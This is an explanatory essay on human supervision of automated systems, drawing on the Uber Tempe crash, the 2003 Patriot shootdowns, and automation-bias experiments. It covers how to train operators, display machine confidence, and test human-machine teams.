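Supervision failed in several ways in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
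|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
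| 0.02 | Gives up control | Begins to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Any driver who saw her pushing the bicycle would have understood that she was crossing. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

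The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. She was also breaking Uber's ban on phones. But the problem was wider than one careless employee, because Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule in less than a year, although it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars.

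Uber's engineers designed the car assuming that the operator would be watching and would catch its errors. They delayed emergency braking for one second because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. At about 43 miles per hour, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. If hard braking could not prevent a crash after that delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The operator's 73 earlier trips on the route had probably given her less and less reason to look for errors.

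Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent test with a dummy, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed significantly.

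About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which the NTSB considers the loss of a safety check. Research on pilots raises some doubt about how much a second observer adds. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated aid had missed. However, few people would watch television for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat, so a second operator might have helped more by keeping the first one attentive than by spotting pedestrians.

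### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, they shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing its pilot. On 25 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The crew that fired saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement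 and fired.

The battery crew had almost no way to check the computer's classification. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so the missing reply was not independent evidence. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

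The computer's criteria were also very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to fit them. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A supervisor in this position has a low c however hard she concentrates, because she has neither the extra context nor the different kind of judgement that would justify having her there.

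The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would be less than half a percent of the total. With the same error rate, trusting the software would therefore be reasonable in a heavy missile attack but reckless in a war like the one in Iraq.

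The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But Patriot successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and a crew that hesitated over every alarm might have let one through. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, and adding an operator without giving her better information would have fixed neither.

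### Speed and lost links

Opponents of human supervision argue that people cannot keep pace with machines. The anti-drone turret at Fort Bragg may have three seconds to hit an approaching drone, and the Uber operator's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The problem gets worse when one person supervises several machines. Rebensky and colleagues cite a simulation in which the workload of an operator of four vehicles exceeded an acceptable level for most of the mission. They also report that a heavy workload can lead people to rely on automation they do not trust.

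Suppose each of the hospital's drones asks the operator for a decision once every two minutes on average, at random moments, and each decision takes her ten seconds. With four drones, a request waits about 2.5 seconds before she can look at it. With ten drones, the average wait is 25 seconds. With twelve, the requests take up all her time and the queue keeps growing. She can then keep up only by approving requests without examining them, so she catches no errors.

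The link to the operator may also fail. An underwater vehicle is out of contact for most of its mission, and an enemy can choose when to jam a drone's radio. Critics conclude that the machine has to be safe even without a supervisor.

Supporters can reply that many important decisions are slower than these. The Patriot crew had a minute, and they needed better information and permission to wait rather than more speed. Where there are only seconds, engineers can let an automatic monitor handle the emergency and leave the person the slower decisions, such as whether to fly at all. This is a good answer for foreseeable hazards such as cranes and pedestrians, but a weaker one for events that nobody foresaw, because an operator who sets the limits before take-off cannot use anything she learns afterwards.

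### Who takes the blame

Another objection is that a supervisor with no real power mainly serves to take the blame. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the operator's role in the Patriot incidents and in the downing of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. In such cases, an army or company can blame the operator and leave the design unchanged.

The two investigations support this objection only in part. The NTSB gave the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. But she was more than a nominal supervisor, because she could have prevented the crash by looking up. The Patriot crew come closer to being nominal supervisors, because they had the authority to hold fire but little reason to use it. The British inquiry found that they had obeyed their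 rules, and it looked beyond the crew for causes in the classification criteria, training, communications and airspace planning.

Responsibility can also improve supervision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding supervisors responsible if they have the time and information to do the job. Without those, the pressure cannot improve their decisions. Removing the supervisor would spare her unfair blame but would not settle who should answer for the machine.

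### Situations that nobody tested

The strongest reason to keep a human supervisor is that testers cannot test every situation. If the system meets one they missed, the supervisor may be the only one who notices. This benefit is hard to see in an average error rate, because most of the average comes from ordinary conditions.

Suppose 95% of the drone's landings take place in familiar conditions, where it makes the wrong choice 0.5% of the time. The other 5% take place in conditions the testers never tried, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Its average error rate is still about 2%. The operator again catches 80% of errors and overrides 3% of correct choices.

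| Conditions | Drone alone | Drone with operator |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (95% of landings) | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Untested (5% of landings) | 30% | 8.1% |
| All landings | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The operator increases errors in familiar conditions but greatly reduces them in untested ones. Even without any change in her skill, intervening only in untested conditions lowers the overall error rate to 0.9%, less than half the drone's rate when it operates alone.

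A human operator is seldom the only possible check on an autonomous system. In Tempe, the automatic emergency braking that Uber had switched off would probably have done more than the operator did. But an automatic check has gaps where its designers failed to foresee something, and a person may fail in different situations. If emergency braking prevents 85% of the remaining collisions, a distracted operator prevents a third, and their failures are independent, the two together would miss only 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 10% of them.

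The 0.9% figure is also optimistic, because the operator has to recognise an untested situation. She may also be worse at catching errors there than in familiar conditions. The pilot who corrected the combat aircraft's wrong turn had only one simple task to watch and a correction planned in advance. The hospital's operator would need to know beforehand which conditions the testers had covered and where the drone had failed.

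## Teaching operators where the machine fails

The medicine drone's testers may know from thousands of simulated landings where it starts to fail, but an operator can't use a performance boundary that depends on five variables. She has a wind reading from the clinic, a light that shows whether the drone has a satellite signal, and perhaps a few seconds to act. The testers therefore have to turn their results into a few conditions she can recognise, with a failure rate and an instruction for each.

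### From test results to a one-page card

Suppose a drone estimates its position less accurately as the wind rises, because gusts shake its camera. The estimate gets even worse when the satellite signal drops out and the drone has to navigate by camera alone. The landing pad is six metres wide, so the drone misses it if the estimate is more than three metres off to either side. The engineers sort simulated landings into four groups, measure the standard deviation of the position error in each, and assume the errors follow a bell curve.

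| Wind at the clinic | Satellite signal | Standard deviation of position error | Landings that miss the pad | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 metres per second | yes | 1.0 metres | 0.3% | Let it land |
| Below 10 metres per second | no | 1.2 metres | 1.2% | Watch, and stop it if it drifts |
| Above 10 metres per second | yes | 1.5 metres | 4.6% | Watch, and stop it if it drifts |
| Above 10 metres per second | no | 2.5 metres | 23% | Send it to the school field |
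| Any wind, with rain | either | not tested | unknown | Do not launch |

If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, for example, a miss is an error of more than two standard deviations, which happens 4.6% of the time.

The instructions also depend on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a missed landing does ten times as much harm as a detour to the school field, which is so large that the drone can hardly miss it. The detour is then worth making when the risk of missing the landing is above 10%, as it is in strong wind without a satellite signal.

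Teaching operators when to let the machine land is as important as warning them about where it fails. By the error formula for supervisors, an operator who catches 80% of bad landings in light wind with a signal will still add more errors than she removes if she wrongly stops more than about 0.2% of good ones. In strong wind without a signal, that limit rises to 24%.

The engineers have to calculate these rates from simulated landings in which each condition occurs as often as it would in service, not from the results of a boundary search. Estimating the 0.3% rate to within about 20% of its value takes about 9,000 simulated landings.

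A short card is also crude. The 4.6% is an average over all strong winds, so the risk is lower at 11 metres per second than at 15. If winter brings stronger winds, the figure will be too low. The engineers might also find that blur in the camera image predicts a miss better than wind. But the operator can read the wind before take-off, when it is still easy to cancel the flight.

### Practising with failures

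An operator who has read the card may still not act on it. In a 2008 experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Practice that included rare failures of the aid made people check its advice more thoroughly. Those who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked least. The researchers concluded that such practice reduces the risk of following bad advice but might not remove it.

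A companion experiment shows more clearly which errors remain. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) had engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the main session, it worked correctly for nine faults, then missed two of the next four and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

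| | Warned only | Warned and had practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little. Four out of five students who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the machine missed. They did about as well as the others on the second, so they seem to have learned from a single real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Practice lets operators experience that first machine failure where it does no damage. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference on the first fault is too large to put down to chance.

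Practice with missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, about equally in both groups. Those who had practised with missed faults had learned to watch for faults when the alarm was silent, but not to doubt the diagnosis when it sounded. In an earlier experiment by the same team, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not watch for faults during silent periods. An operator who has practised only with a drone that drifts off course may therefore not notice when it flies steadily towards the wrong pad.

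Practice works better when the practised failure matches the later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Of those who had already received one, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Even 20.4% is far below 74%, perhaps because these students first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand.

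Over a two-hour session, students who had encountered an early machine failure checked 97% of the data needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not. The effect lasted within the session, but the experiment does not show whether it would last until the next yearly training day.

Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why the 11 students had followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the data. The other five had looked at everything they needed, so telling them to check more would not have helped. Four of these five seemed to have had little or no awareness of what the data showed.

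The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. In both, experiencing a failure cut later errors of the same kind by more than three quarters but did not eliminate them, and practice with faults the machine missed did not stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. The review also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so an operator who practises failures with nothing else to do may still miss them when busy.

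### Describing the limits in advance

Telling operators about a machine's weaknesses is cheaper than staging failures, but manufacturers may worry that it will put people off using the machine. Two driving-simulator experiments tested this with a car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet. At one point the car malfunctioned, gave a signal and stopped safely at the roadside. Drivers rated their trust on a scale from one to seven throughout.

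The second experiment compared two groups of drivers. One group knew only that the car had a safe mode. The other had been told that large reflecting surfaces, such as the white side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and had been shown a malfunction during the practice drive. In the first experiment, all the drivers had experienced a malfunction in practice, but nobody had told them why it happened.

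| What drivers had before the main drive | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration without a reason (first experiment) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Demonstration and reason (second experiment) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust barely changed among the drivers who knew the reason, while in the other two groups it dipped and then recovered. A demonstration without a reason apparently did not prevent the dip, which suggests that the reason mattered more, though this compares groups from separate experiments. The information also did not noticeably lower trust before the main drive of the second experiment. Informed drivers rated their trust at 5.19 and the others at 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

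The evidence for protection is weaker than it looks in the table. The two groups from the second experiment had only 11 and 12 drivers, and the researchers did not directly test whether one dip was larger than the other. They also measured trust only through drivers' own reports. The car handled the malfunction by itself, but steady trust would be a bad sign in a driver who had to take the wheel. Trust also did not always recover. In the first experiment, it fell after a second request to take over and was lower still at the last measurement, whether or not the car had malfunctioned earlier.

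Working operators also seem to trust automation more when they understand it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres, where software sets the routes for trains. The strongest element of the signallers' trust was how well they understood the software, whereas in laboratory studies trust usually depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is. This may be because the software was so dependable that the signallers differed little in how reliable they thought it was.

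The signallers' way of working is also a good model for the instructions on an operator's card. The software does not show which route it will set next, so the signallers predict this from experience. They rarely switch it off altogether. They disable it on one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before the software does, and leave it to run the rest. The hospital's operator could take over the landing and let the drone fly the other four kilometres. Balfe and colleagues related the signallers' interventions to their trust, but this does not show how often the interventions improved matters.

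### Showing confidence and reasons

A drone could also display its own estimate of the risk on each landing, so that the operator needs no card. The figures have to match the results. If the drone shows 95% confidence on 200 landings, about 190 should succeed. The figures also have to differ between good landings and bad ones. If a drone lands correctly 98% of the time and always shows 98%, the figure is accurate on average but doesn't help the operator decide which landing to stop.

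A display can meet both requirements on average and still fail in the most dangerous cases. If the drone misidentifies the white lines of a tennis court as the landing pad, the display may show 99% confidence, because the drone calculates its confidence from the same error. An operator who has learned to intervene only at low confidence will let it land. Testers should check the display separately in each condition on the card and look especially for failures at high confidence.

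A machine's explanations can mislead in a similar way. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations helped mainly when people could use them to check the answer. Some explanations made people more confident in an AI's output without making their judgements more accurate. The message "landing pad found, wind within limits" sounds just as sensible when the drone has mistaken the tennis court for the pad. A picture of the spot where the drone is about to land would be more useful, because the operator can compare it with what she knows of the village.

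Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average. Explanations that people can check could still help, because the average may combine them with explanations that only sound convincing.

### Explaining an error afterwards

An explanation can restore trust after a machine fails, though perhaps more than is warranted. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military scouting missions. A partner that could detect explosives led the way, a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone.

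The partner then gave a different explanation on each mission. On one, it said it had made an error because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route to save time, knowing that this was risky. Students rated the partner from one to five on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
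|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, all three ratings rose, and two returned almost to their starting levels. After the choice explanation, only the ability rating recovered, and the benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the robot and human partners. This adds to doubts about whether people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people, though both partners were characters on a screen, which may have hidden a difference.

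Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may be due to time passing without another explosion. Time can't account for the difference between the two explanations, because the missions followed the same schedule. The students gave only ratings, and they had instructions to follow the partner throughout, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have stopped following it.

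Students thought the partner more capable after it explained its error than they had a few minutes earlier, which should worry a trainer. The partner had just told them that its sensor could not detect an explosive on the route, and nobody had repaired the sensor. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission may have worked as an apology, and report that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. This distinction is dangerous for an operator, because a robot with good judgement and a weak sensor can still lead her into a minefield.

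The choice explanation reduced goodwill toward the partner but was arguably more useful, because students who heard it knew the partner would risk their safety to go faster. To help an operator on the next mission, an explanation should cover when the problem is likely to recur and what she should do then. For example, if she knows the sensor misses explosives in wet ground, she can keep the robot on the road after rain.

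### A manual for supervising agents

All these remedies assume that the operator can recognise a failure. The test pilot who corrected the combat aircraft's wrong turn argues in War on the Rocks that this is becoming harder. When a conventional aircraft does something unexpected, its crew assume a malfunction, and when it loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed list of actions. But an AI agent can find a solution that its operator did not anticipate, so unexpected behaviour may be correct. Crews who reject everything they don't understand will lose much of the agent's value.

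The article describes an aircraft patrolling a set area. If one corner becomes unavailable, a human pilot easily adjusts the route, but the agent's options multiply. It may stop following the boundary and cut across the corner to cover more ground. The operator must then quickly decide whether the agent has found a better route or is failing to stay within the boundary. The US Air Force has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for these aircraft. The pilot who reviewed them found no guidance on how operators can tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

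The pilot proposes a separate manual for supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. It would have three main features:

- It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot with 20 years of close air support might struggle to switch to stealth bombing, while an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might find a new mission easier than an area of a different shape.
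- It would state the risk as a probability.
- It would take into account how much attention the operator can spare.

A probability helps with surprises because their meaning depends on the conditions. Suppose the agent malfunctions in 1% of its manoeuvres in familiar conditions, and every malfunction looks surprising. Another 4% of its correct manoeuvres also look surprising. When the operator sees a surprising turn, the chance that the agent is malfunctioning is

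0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 20%

In an area of a shape it has not trained on, it might malfunction 20% of the time. The same turn then indicates a malfunction with a probability of

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04) ≈ 86%

An operator without these figures would have no reason to treat the two turns differently. She also has to consider the consequences, because even a 20% chance of malfunction justifies an override if another aircraft is close by.

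The same calculation can include the operator's attention. If an operator with one aircraft catches 80% of malfunctions, the 1% risk falls to 0.2%. If she has four aircraft and catches only 33%, it falls to 0.67%. A commander who accepts no more than 0.5% could allow the task when she has one aircraft but not when she has four.

Rating tasks by their difficulty for the machine has good support, since one of the driving systems that Bulat and colleagues tested needed the most room at one kind of obstacle and the least at another. A single manual for every aircraft is harder to defend, because an agent that keeps inside a boundary in a slow, agile aircraft may overshoot it in a fast one. A shared manual could supply the task categories and the method, but testers would have to measure the probabilities for each aircraft and again after each major update. In combat, the probabilities would also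 depend on what the enemy does.

Even accurate figures would not be enough if operators only read them. The students who had only a warning about the aid were much like pilots with only a manual, and most of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Pilots in the engine-fire experiment had a sensible rule in mind but did not follow it. Operators would therefore probably need simulator training as well as the manual.

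That training should include surprising manoeuvres that are correct as well as ones that are wrong, with feedback after each. If every surprise in training is a malfunction, operators will learn to override them all, which is the habit the pilot wants to break. The experiments on failure practice offer little guidance on how to balance the two. Bahner and colleagues, for instance, counted how often students accepted wrong diagnoses but not how often they rejected correct ones.

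### Judging one's own trust

Asking operators after training whether they now know when to trust the machine is not a reliable test of trust calibration. Calibration is a match between a person's trust and the machine's performance, and people can directly observe only their own trust. An operator who believes that the drone misses the pad once in 1,000 landings will feel that her high trust is justified. If it actually misses once in 50, she will feel just as justified until she sees enough misses to change her mind.

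Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated how much they trusted it, how well their trust matched its performance and how much they relied on it. People who trusted their system more also thought their trust matched its performance better. Each standard deviation of additional trust went with a 0.63 standard deviation increase in this self-rated match. The self-rated match was linked about as strongly to reliance.

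We would expect these answers from people whose trust is well placed, but also from people who trust a poor system too much. The survey can't distinguish the two groups because it did not measure how well any of the systems performed. Rehman cautions that the ratings do not establish that people's trust was actually calibrated.

Looking back on one's own behaviour is not a reliable check either. The four students who looked at all the data without taking it in could truthfully have said they had verified the diagnosis. It is more useful to ask the hospital's operator how many of the next 100 landings in strong wind without a satellite signal she expects to miss the pad. If she answers two, she has not learned the card, even if she feels confident.

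## Testing the human and the machine as a team

An operator who has learned the card still has to use it while the drone is flying. The hospital could test the drone for a year and examine the operator on every line of the card without finding out how many bad landings the two will make together.

Suppose the sonar software mislabels 10 of 100 images, and the operator mislabels 20 when she works alone. Each image shows either a mine or a harmless object, so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. If they never err on the same image, they disagree about 30 images. Together they could then make anywhere from no errors, if the operator always sides with the right answer, to 30, if she always sides with the wrong one. Both outcomes fit the same two test results, because separate tests don't show which images both get wrong or whose answer the operator chooses when they differ.

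People also behave differently when a machine is doing the work. A test of the Tempe operator's own driving would not have shown that she would look down for a third of the trip once the software was driving. The formula for a supervisor's errors depends on the share of machine errors the supervisor corrects and the share of correct machine actions the supervisor overrides. Testers can measure these only while the supervisor works with that machine. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its current measures rely on single-use test cases that do not account for people and machines performing as partners.

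### What to test when the person approves, supervises or is absent

When a person approves each action, the Department of Defense recommends concentrating on the interface, which has to present the machine's recommendation in a way that allows an informed decision. The hospital might test two screens with the same mix of good and bad landing spots. One shows only the message "pad found", and the other adds a picture of the spot. If operators reject 30% of the bad spots with the message alone and 80% with the picture, the first screen is at fault, because nothing else has changed.

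When the person supervises, testers have to measure the machine's alerts and her responses separately. Suppose the drone raises an alert for 90% of its bad landings, and the operator stops 80% of those in time. She also stops a fifth of the bad landings that come without an alert. Together they stop

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the bad landings. Raising the share of alerts to 95% would bring the total to 77%, while raising her response rate to 90% would bring it to 83%. Engineers who knew only the 74% could easily spend their money on the alerts.

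When nobody is in contact with the machine, testers check whether it works reliably within the commander's intent. Suppose the hospital sends a vaccine that spoils if it gets warm, and the radio link fails behind a ridge. The drone finds people on the landing field, waits an hour for them to leave, and lands with a ruined vaccine. It followed every instruction, but the hospital wanted the vaccine either delivered in usable condition or brought back. Testers therefore have to write down the intended result before the flight. The department expects these tests may need more realistic and changeable settings than tests with a person present, which often use a simulator or controlled conditions.

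Changes between these positions during a mission also need testing. The department wants testers to include cases in which the machine depends on a person to step in and nobody does. A tester could tell the operator to ignore a request for a landing decision, then check that the drone hovers for a while and turns back while it still has enough charge to get home.

### Measuring the team

The hospital needs several measures, because a team can do well on one and badly on another.

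| Measure | What it means | How the hospital could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Whether the team did its job | Count deliveries that arrive usable, on time and without harm |
| Situation awareness | Whether the operator perceives what is happening, understands it and can predict what comes next | Pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask where the drone is, what it is doing and what it will do next |
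| Workload | How much of her capacity the job takes up | Count the radio calls she misses while supervising |
| Response time | How long she takes to act correctly | Time the interval between the first sign of trouble and her command |
| Over-reliance | The share of wrong actions she accepts | Divide the wrong landings she allows by all wrong landings |
| Under-reliance | The share of right actions she rejects | Divide the correct landings she stops by all correct landings |

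Suppose two operators each supervise 40 simulated landings, ten of them wrong. The first allows four of the wrong landings and stops three of the 30 correct ones, so her over-reliance is 40% and her under-reliance 10%. The second allows seven wrong landings and stops no correct ones, so her over-reliance is 70% and her under-reliance zero. Both made seven errors, but they need different training, and the second is more likely to let someone get hurt.

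Response time is easy to misread, because decisions can get faster when a tool presents the right facts sooner or when people stop checking what it recommends. Testers need the error rates to tell which has happened. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports on a two-week US Air Force trial of companies' AI tools for battle management in May 2026. The colonel in charge described "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" before his team had finished analysing the data.

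The Department of Defense also warns against relying on questionnaires about users' opinions. An operator can't report a failure she didn't notice, and she may truthfully report a light workload because she has stopped checking. Questionnaires still help explain what testers observe. If two operators allow the same bad landing, one may have missed the problem while the other saw it but trusted the drone over her own judgment. The first might need a clearer screen and the second more practice with failures.

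The U.S. Army's *Research Suggests Soldiers, AI Are Trusting One Another* describes a study that combined several methods to assess trust in human-autonomy teams. The researchers hoped to use the data to improve the interface, the machine's behaviour, and the form, timing and amount of communication. A designer could not tell from a single trust rating which of these to change.

### Running the trial

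A useful trial compares the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same scenarios. Suppose a hospital's drones make bad landings 12% of the time when operators fly them by hand, 9% when operators supervise them and 8% when they fly unsupervised. The supervising operators are adding errors overall, but if the hospital hadn't tested the drones alone, it would see only the improvement from 12% to 9% and conclude that the combination works. Half the operators should fly by hand first and half supervise first, so that practice and tiredness do not favour one arrangement.

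Few landings go wrong on their own, so testers have to cause failures. The department recommends giving testers a separate interface from which they can alter sensor readings, introduce software faults or override the controls during a run. Testers want to see both how the software recovers and what the operator does. For example, they might shift the drone's estimate of its position by four metres, so that it heads for the edge of the pad, but leave the camera picture unchanged so that the operator can spot the error. If they falsified both, she would have no better chance of noticing the error than the Patriot crew had.

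The injected failures should include silent ones, wrong recommendations and false alarms, since students who had practised with missed faults still accepted wrong diagnoses. In a live flight, a runtime monitor or a safety pilot has to keep the injected failure from doing harm. If the monitor acts before the operator does, the testers should let her continue from that point in the simulator to see whether she would have stepped in.

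The department also wants trials to account for the operator's stress, workload and fatigue. Testers need to combine these conditions. Suppose an operator has eight seconds after the first visible sign of trouble to stop a landing. An operator with one drone needs four seconds to notice and react, and an operator with four drones needs seven. A poor radio link adds two seconds. Either the extra drones or the poor link alone would leave enough time to stop the landing, but together they raise the total to nine seconds, which is too long.

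| | Good link | Poor link |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Four drones | 7 seconds | 9 seconds |

The operator is too late to stop the landing only when both the workload and the link are bad. Testers who changed only one of them would see her stop it every time. Comparing the start and end of a night shift as well doubles the combinations from four to eight, and each one needs enough operators to give a meaningful result.

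Researchers can get more runs by simulating the people. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) ran five scenarios 50 times each, with five simulated humans and five simulated robots. Repetition made the averages stable, but it could not correct wrong assumptions about how people behave. The comparisons are also hard to interpret. In the scenario with unreliable robots, reliability was 40% instead of the baseline 70%, but the robots were also less transparent and more autonomous, and the humans trusted them more at the start, so a poor result could have come from any of the four changes. Researchers can use such a simulation to choose what to try with real operators, preferably one change at a time.

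### How often to make the machine fail

To learn how well real operators will monitor a system in service, testers have to expose them to failures at a realistic rate, but that rate produces hardly any data. Suppose 13 operators each supervise 20 landings in familiar conditions, where the drone fails in 0.5% of landings. The 260 landings will include 1.3 failures on average, and there is a 27% chance they will include none.

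If the testers instead make a quarter of the landings fail, they get 65 failures. The operators will soon expect trouble at every landing and watch more closely than they ever would at work. The 65 results are also worth less than they seem, because an operator who misses one failure is more likely to miss the next. With five failures per operator and a correlation of 0.3 between one operator's results, the trial has about as much information as

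65 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent results.

A compromise is to let each operator supervise a long run of good landings and then inject one failure. If 10 of the 13 operators catch it, the observed detection rate is 77%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 92%. The team might miss anywhere from one failure in twelve to one in two, and a commander would probably want a narrower estimate before letting the aircraft fly over a village.

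Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either side of 77% would take about 68 operators. Comparing two screens would take more: if operators catch 77% of failures with one screen and 90% with the other, the testers need about 125 operators per screen for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can't reuse the same 13 people, because each operator, like the students with the diagnostic aid, can be properly surprised only once.

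Testers can learn more from a small group by recording what operators do when nothing goes wrong. In all 260 landings, they can record whether the operator looked at the camera picture during the last ten metres. If operators looked in 95% of landings in the first hour but only 40% in the third, the testers have good reason to worry before any failure occurs. An operator can look without noticing a problem, so the testers still need the injected failure. After it, they can make failures frequent for the rest of the session to learn which kinds the operator recognises. They should report the two parts of the session separately, because only the first resembles ordinary work.

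### What the Army's trials show

The US Army has tried such teams with small numbers of soldiers. In an Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026, which Military Times describes, 13 soldiers operated a mixed air and ground formation in a simulation for two weeks. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future type of vertical-lift aircraft and shared "launched effects", which are small uncrewed aircraft that other vehicles release. People controlled the opposing force and could adapt to what the formation did, which made the test harder than one with a scripted enemy.

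The researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. The soldiers' reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers took this as a sign that such teaming is feasible under the tested conditions without an unsustainable mental burden.

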